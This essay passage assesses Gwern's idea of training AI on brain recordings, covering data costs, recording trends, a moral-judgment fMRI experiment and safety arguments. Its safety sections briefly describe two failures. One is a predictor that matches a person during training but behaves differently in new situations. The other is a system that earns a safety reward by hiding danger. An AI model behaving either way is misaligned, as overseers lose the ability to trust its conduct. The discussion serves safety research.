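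Gwern compared the field to deep learning in 2008 and added in the same reply that brain research had nothing like ImageNet, which helped deep learning take off. Deep learning's breakthrough came in 2012, four years after the date Gwern chose for the comparison. Brain imitation has not had a similar breakthrough in the eight years since the essay.

The objection is strongest for fMRI. Mineault and colleagues note that each voxel averages the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and that many different models explain fMRI data equally well. An average can still show that a brain treats cats and dogs as similar, which may be why the gains so far have come in recognizing images and speech. An average is much less likely to show the steps someone takes to solve a problem.

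### What an hour of recording is worth

There are also cheaper ways to learn from people than recording their brains. Mineault and colleagues compare how much information people convey through speech with how much computers can decode from their brains. The last column below shows the total for an hour.

| Source | Bits per second | Kilobytes in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 39 | 17.6 |
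| Electrodes in the brain, decoding speech | 13.3 | 6.0 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| EEG, spelling | 1.3 | 0.6 |

An hour of recorded speech thus yields more than five times as much information as an hour of fMRI decoding, and it doesn't require a scanner, a technician or coolant for the magnet. EEG can reach 16.9 bits per second when people stare at flickering targets on a screen, but those bits mostly show which target they are looking at.

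In 2024 the freely accessible archives held about 100,000 hours of neural data from people and animals. If every hour provided as much information as an hour of fMRI decoding, the whole collection would come to about 0.3 gigabytes. Developers train language models on terabytes of text.

Decoding rates, though, measure how fast a computer can identify a message or choice, which brain imitation does not require. They do not measure everything a network could learn from a recording. At the fMRI rate, the 6.4 hours of scans used to brain-tune each speech model would contain only about 20 kilobytes, yet the models improved on five of six tasks. Training may therefore extract information that decoding misses.

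Mineault and colleagues think brain data could be worth its cost in two situations. One is when people cannot express the information through behavior, as Gwern suggested for some moral judgments and feelings of safety. The other is when brain data provides more bits per dollar. They consider implanted electrodes and functional ultrasound, which tracks blood flow in the brain, better candidates than fMRI for collecting data at scale.

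Even supporters of the idea set a minimum quality for the brain data. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, a later proposal to train networks on data from brain implants, calls this the fastest way to human-level AI that shares human values. But it rates EEG caps as probably too weak, and suggests spending the money on more people without caps instead.

### How fast the data is growing

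Gwern expected exponential progress in brain imaging to ease the shortage. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with calcium imaging, which uses a microscope to watch neurons light up as they fire. Over a decade, that means about 4 times as many neurons with electrodes and 76 times as many with calcium imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues, who also count how often each neuron is sampled, find that recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, which works out to a doubling roughly every two and a half years.

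These trends come largely from animals. Calcium imaging now covers about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but light scatters in deeper tissue, and the method is hard to use in people. If the trend continued to 2035, calcium imaging would cover 10 million neurons, or about 0.01% of those in a human brain.

Exponential growth in data may also bring only steady gains. The models of neural activity that Mineault and colleagues examined improved by roughly the same amount each time the data grew by the same factor. *OmniMouse* (2026) used one of the largest collections of recordings so far, covering 3.1 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice. Its predictions kept improving with more data, while the benefit of making the model larger leveled off, so the shortage of recordings was still the limit even for one part of a mouse's brain.

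Pooling recordings helps, as Gwern's third and fourth premises require. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a model trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice as they watched action films. Mineault and colleagues report that this shared model needed only 16 minutes of data from a new mouse to reach performance that otherwise took 76 minutes. But the model, like *OmniMouse*, only predicts brain activity.

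Human datasets are growing too. Stanford University plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That is about 140 hours per person, far more than in the speech studies. The project would use the data to model the human brain, but it is unclear how useful this would be for other AI systems.

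### What frontier models learned from

Developers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 by training them on text, images, code and other things people had made, then improving them with human feedback and reinforcement learning. Copying what human brains had produced was enough to give these systems very broad abilities. Gwern was right that AI could gain a great deal by imitating people, but the imitation that worked at scale did not require brain recordings.

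Brain data now plays little part in Gwern's account of AI progress. In the 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Gwern credits large amounts of computing power and data, and calls GPT-3 the crucial test of that view. Gwern also says there is "no general master algorithm" behind intelligence, only a great many special cases that a brain or network learns. In the 2018 essay, Gwern had hoped to capture a generic algorithm that all brains share. A network could still learn special cases from brain recordings, but text contains a vast number of them and costs far less.

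The 2026 LessWrong post reviews 20 major advances in deep learning and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used for images. None of the 20 consists of training on brain recordings. AI companies disclose little about their training data, so some may have experimented with such recordings, but the known methods explain the progress well without them.

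The author estimates from this history and from research spending that neuroscience speeds up AI by about 3%, and that $100 million spent on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. These estimates are weaker evidence about Gwern's proposal, because nobody has tried brain imitation with nearly as much data and computing power as language models use. The author also considers a scenario in which deep learning stalls and neuroscience supplies the missing idea. A 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years would give an average speedup of 10%, which the author thinks is generous.

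Netholabs, a British startup, is pursuing an approach close to Gwern's. It wants to record detailed brain activity and behavior from living animals and use the data to train large models. It argues that today's leading systems still learn inefficiently and handle space and movement poorly, and that brain data could fix this. Its stated ultimate goal is uploading human minds, so it plans to use partial data to improve AI on the way to emulation, as Gwern predicted in 2020. Movement is a sensible place to start, since text contains little information about how to control a body. The company would still have to show that training on brain recordings improves movement more than spending the same money on video, simulation or more practice with robots.

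## Would an AI trained to imitate brains be safer?

Gwern also warned in the 2020 LessWrong comment that a network trained on many people's brains would not be any specific person, so it would lack whatever safety guarantees people expect from an upload, and that it would arrive years or decades before an upload. Gwern did not call such a network dangerous or endorse the guarantees. But anyone who hopes uploads will be the safe route to AGI may have to deal with a brain-imitating network first. In the Reddit discussion of the 2018 essay, Gwern suggested that the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford, might consider this middle ground if it ever updated its roadmap to emulation.

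### What people expect from an upload

The case for uploads rests on trust in particular people. If someone is kind and sensible, a faithful copy should be too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 summary for an online reading group, lists three possible advantages of emulations over other AI: we better understand how they would perform, they would inherit human values, and they might produce a slower take-off, meaning a slower rise from human-level AI to something far more capable.

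Our understanding of people would be much less useful for predicting how a brain-imitating network would behave. Bostrom's argument is already weaker for modified emulations, because they are harder to predict. A network trained on many people's brain recordings and ordinary training data would be even less like any actual person. Its responses to pictures or speech might resemble ours, but developers would have to test how it acts, as with any other AI.

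It is even less clear that the network would inherit human values. According to *Superintelligence 27*, inheriting them might require a more faithful copy than an agent needs to do useful work. Gwern's proposal uses brain data to make networks more capable, and it could do that long before a network acquired anything like a conscience.

People are imperfect models for a safe AI. Mineault and colleagues point to war, prejudice and how easily people can be manipulated, and warn that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these flaws. They would rather copy selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. Pooling recordings from many people might dilute one person's vices, but it would also prevent developers from choosing one trustworthy person for the AI to imitate.

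The argument for a slower take-off does not apply to a network trained to imitate brains. Emulations might improve slowly because they run inefficiently, or because they would be faster and more numerous than people without being much better thinkers. A brain-imitating network would avoid the computation needed to simulate a brain, and it would also learn from ordinary data, so its ability would not be limited to the human level.

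Gwern's later proposal in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* might restore some of the lost assurance, because researchers would adapt the shared model to one person and could then compare the model's choices with that person's. The training data could include personality tests. The comparison would still cover only the situations that researchers thought to test, and the shared model would fill in whatever the scans had missed.

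### Learning how people judge

Brain imitation might make AI safer even if it doesn't copy a whole person. Designers want AI to do what they mean, which is often hard to put into words. Someone may sense that a plan is unfair before they can explain why, so *WBE and DRL* suggests using brain signals as a reward.

Mineault and colleagues, who cite Gwern's essay, propose using brain data for process supervision, which trains a model on how to reach an answer as well as on the answer itself. They argue that matching how people decide may generalize better than matching what they say. Suppose two people both say it is wrong to leave a restaurant without paying, but one is thinking of the harm to the owner and the other of getting caught. Their answers might differ if nobody were watching. Training a model only on their answers would not determine which reason it learns, whereas brain recordings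 might distinguish the two.

That would require recordings that capture people's reasons, and fMRI may be too coarse to do this. A brain's first reaction can also differ from the judgment a person reaches after thinking it over, so designers would have to decide which one the model should learn.

It also matters whether the network imitates brain activity or treats it as a reward. In the Reddit discussion, theonlyduffman doubted that the recordings were precise enough but thought AI safety would need systems that imitate people. The reason was over-optimization, in which a system that pushes hard on an imperfect measure of success tends to score well without achieving the real goal. A system that only does what a person would do has less incentive to exploit flaws in the measure.

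Using brain signals as a reward brings the problem back, because a system rewarded for an observer's feeling of safety could earn that reward either by being safe or by hiding the danger. A harmless example is the simulated robot arm that became too cautious when the brain signal was given too much weight.

Mineault and colleagues note that when designers combine several goals into one objective as weighted terms, a single term often dominates. If an AI were trained both to imitate brains and to do an ordinary task, the task loss could dominate the brain term meant to teach values, since the task loss is what makes the product useful.

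### A test with moral judgments

Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of the idea in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used existing fMRI scans of people who read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each action from 1 to 4. They trained four language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from the text of the stories. The models were BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, which have 108 million to 864 million parameters and are tiny by current standards.

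The researchers also trained the models on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a set of questions about everyday moral judgments. If the brain data helped, models trained on both should have answered new ETHICS questions better than models trained on ETHICS alone. The average accuracies were as follows.

| Model | ETHICS only | ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| BERT-large | 59.2% | 62.0% |
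| RoBERTa-large | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Two models did slightly better with brain data and two did worse. Accuracy varied so much between runs of the same model, from about 50% to over 90% for RoBERTa-large, that none of these differences means much. DeBERTa's large drop comes from comparing three runs with nine. After 450 training runs, Karpov and colleagues concluded that the fMRI data did not improve accuracy.

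The training also did not make the models more brain-like. The researchers used each model's activations to predict brain activity held out from training, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect. For DeBERTa, training on both sources changed the average correlation from 0.271 to 0.273. For BERT-large it fell from 0.217 to 0.213, and for RoBERTa-large from 0.173 to 0.156. The models also predicted activity in regions involved in moral reasoning no better than in visual regions, which the researchers included as a control.

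The experiment never produced a model that judged more as people do, so it gives little evidence about whether such a model would be safer. Karpov and colleagues think the field needs more brain recordings of people reasoning about morality. That is plausible, since brain-tuning with hours of scans from each person raised brain alignment in some speech models. But more data would not fix the choice of test, because ETHICS measures whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and a model with that knowledge can still act wrongly.

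### Imitating one person

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a LessWrong post that does not discuss Gwern's proposal, makes a more ambitious case for safety through imitation. It proposes imitating one particular person, whose copy would probably care about the original and share most of the original's goals. If the technology to scan that person's brain is unavailable, a network would learn to predict the person's actions, with help from recordings of brain activity.

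The recordings are meant to answer an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He argues that predicting what a person will do is harder than being that person, because a predictor has to give a probability for every action the person might take. Training could therefore produce something smarter than the person, which works out what the person would do, as an actor does when playing a role. Such a network could match the person throughout training and then behave quite differently in a new situation.

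Detailed brain data would make prediction much easier, so a network could do well just by running something like the person's own thought process. But if the recordings are too recent, the network can read off a decision the person has already made. The post proposes supplying older and older recordings as training goes on, so that the network has to work out more of the decision itself.

The author admits that nobody yet knows how to ensure such a network would generalize correctly. The training environment must also be set up so that the network has to model only the person, not the outside world. The author insists on training from scratch, because a network built on a large existing model might start out much smarter than the person it imitates. Gwern's proposal, by contrast, adds brain data to networks that are already powerful. The author concedes that the version with the better safety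 argument would be less capable and more expensive.

### Drives and learning

Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience to make AI safer, divides the brain into two kinds of system. One kind, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives that make pain feel bad and food feel good when a person is hungry. Byrnes thinks these drives are the source of human social instincts, and so of friendship and morality.

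This division is central to Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI, meaning AGI that uses learning and motivation algorithms similar to the brain's. If engineers work out how the cortex learns before they understand the drives, they could build something as clever as a person but without the instincts that make most people safe to live with. Byrnes fears that this order is more likely, because most researchers who are good at algorithms study the cortex and closely connected regions.

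Byrnes's concern also applies to Gwern's proposal, though he was not writing about it. EEG mainly records activity in the cortex, and the image experiments used recordings from the visual cortex. Drives affect the cortex, so a network could learn to predict the activity that accompanies guilt or sympathy without being motivated by it. Whether the network would also act on what it predicts depends on the rest of its training, and none of the experiments so far tested this.

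Recordings can also miss slow processes. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes describes how people and animals learn to avoid a food that made them sick. The aversion forms if nausea follows the meal by a few hours, but not if it follows by seconds or days. Chemical changes in the neurons seem to track the delay. They begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste, and some last about eight hours. An hour-long recording of those neurons would show behavior that depended on a meal eaten before it began.

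Byrnes's post argues against building an upload from measurements of individual neurons without understanding what they do. A commenter who had been in a workshop group with Gwern on "Lo-Fi Uploading" agreed that this would be far too complex. The commenter proposed that the group instead collect large amounts of data on what goes into a brain and what comes out, and train a network to behave the same way, starting with a mouse in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors. The network wouldn't need to have the same chemistry as the mouse if its behavior matched.

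That answers the objection about chemistry, provided the data cover enough time and enough kinds of situation. Byrnes also doubts that imitation can reproduce the ability to keep learning, and this is harder to answer. People learn by changing the connections in their brains, but a network's weights stay fixed after ordinary imitation training, so it can adapt only through its temporary activations.

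Byrnes illustrates the problem with a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the subject even if given a shelf of textbooks as input, while a person could after some weeks of study. Byrnes said nobody had run this experiment.

Others reply that a model can write notes to itself and use each one as input for the next step. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes that help it understand. A network could also keep changing its weights, in which case imitation would train the learning procedure itself, as in meta-learning. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if designers already had a family of learning algorithms that included the human one.

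This brings the dispute close to Gwern's hope of capturing the generic algorithm that all brains run. But Gwern's training loop lacks the adaptation step, so it would not teach a network to learn as people do. This matters for safety because a network that resembled people at first but learned by some other method could drift away from human judgment as it learned.

### Does brain research speed up unsafe AI?

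Bostrom expected attempts at emulation to lead to brain-inspired AI before they produced a faithful copy of anyone. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eth reports that Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI a less safe route to AGI than either emulation or AI designed from the ground up, partly because its design would be messier.

Some critics conclude that emulation research is harmful by default. They argue that it improves safety only once there is a faithful copy of a trustworthy person, and that long before then, researchers will have partial models of the brain that other developers can use to make AI more capable. Using machine learning to fill the gaps in an emulation makes this worse. Finding something that works is easier than finding what the human brain does, so each filled gap can add ability without making the system more human.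 The critics are writing about emulation, but their argument applies more strongly to a brain-imitating network, which relies on machine learning for nearly everything.

Eth and Byrnes reply by defending only some kinds of brain research. Eth argues that much smaller probes for recording neurons could improve safety by favoring emulation over brain-inspired AI. Byrnes supports mapping the brain's connections. In the cortex, such a map would mostly show what one brain has learned, and little about how it learns. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, it would help researchers understand hundreds of specialized circuits, including those behind social instincts. Byrnes therefore expects the maps to help safety more than capability.

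Gwern's proposal challenges both replies. Better probes would also supply recordings for training AI to imitate brains, an approach Gwern expects to be useful well before emulation is. Gwern suggested in 2020 that a network could benefit from what a brain has already learned. If so, maps of the cortex could speed up AI even if researchers discover nothing from them about how the cortex learns.

So far, though, brain data has added little to AI's abilities, so it has probably done little harm by speeding AI up. Research on innate drives looks like the safer choice under either view, because it could help designers give an AI good motives without making it much more capable.

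### Consent and privacy

Larger collections of brain data would also affect the people who provide them. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) examines general-purpose models trained on large sets of brain recordings. Developers often combine hospital and research scans, some decades old, with data from commercial devices such as EEG headbands. The paper lists training other AI systems among the likely uses.

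A patient who agreed to an EEG for epilepsy did not necessarily agree to have the recording used to build AGI. Players whose headsets track their eyes may not realize they are supplying training data. The recordings could also be used against people. In the Reddit discussion, theonlyduffman expected this kind of research to yield impressive lie detection within several years. Hanley and colleagues suggest basing the rules for such data less on ownership and copyright, which dominate disputes over text, and more on stewardship, dignity and collective control.
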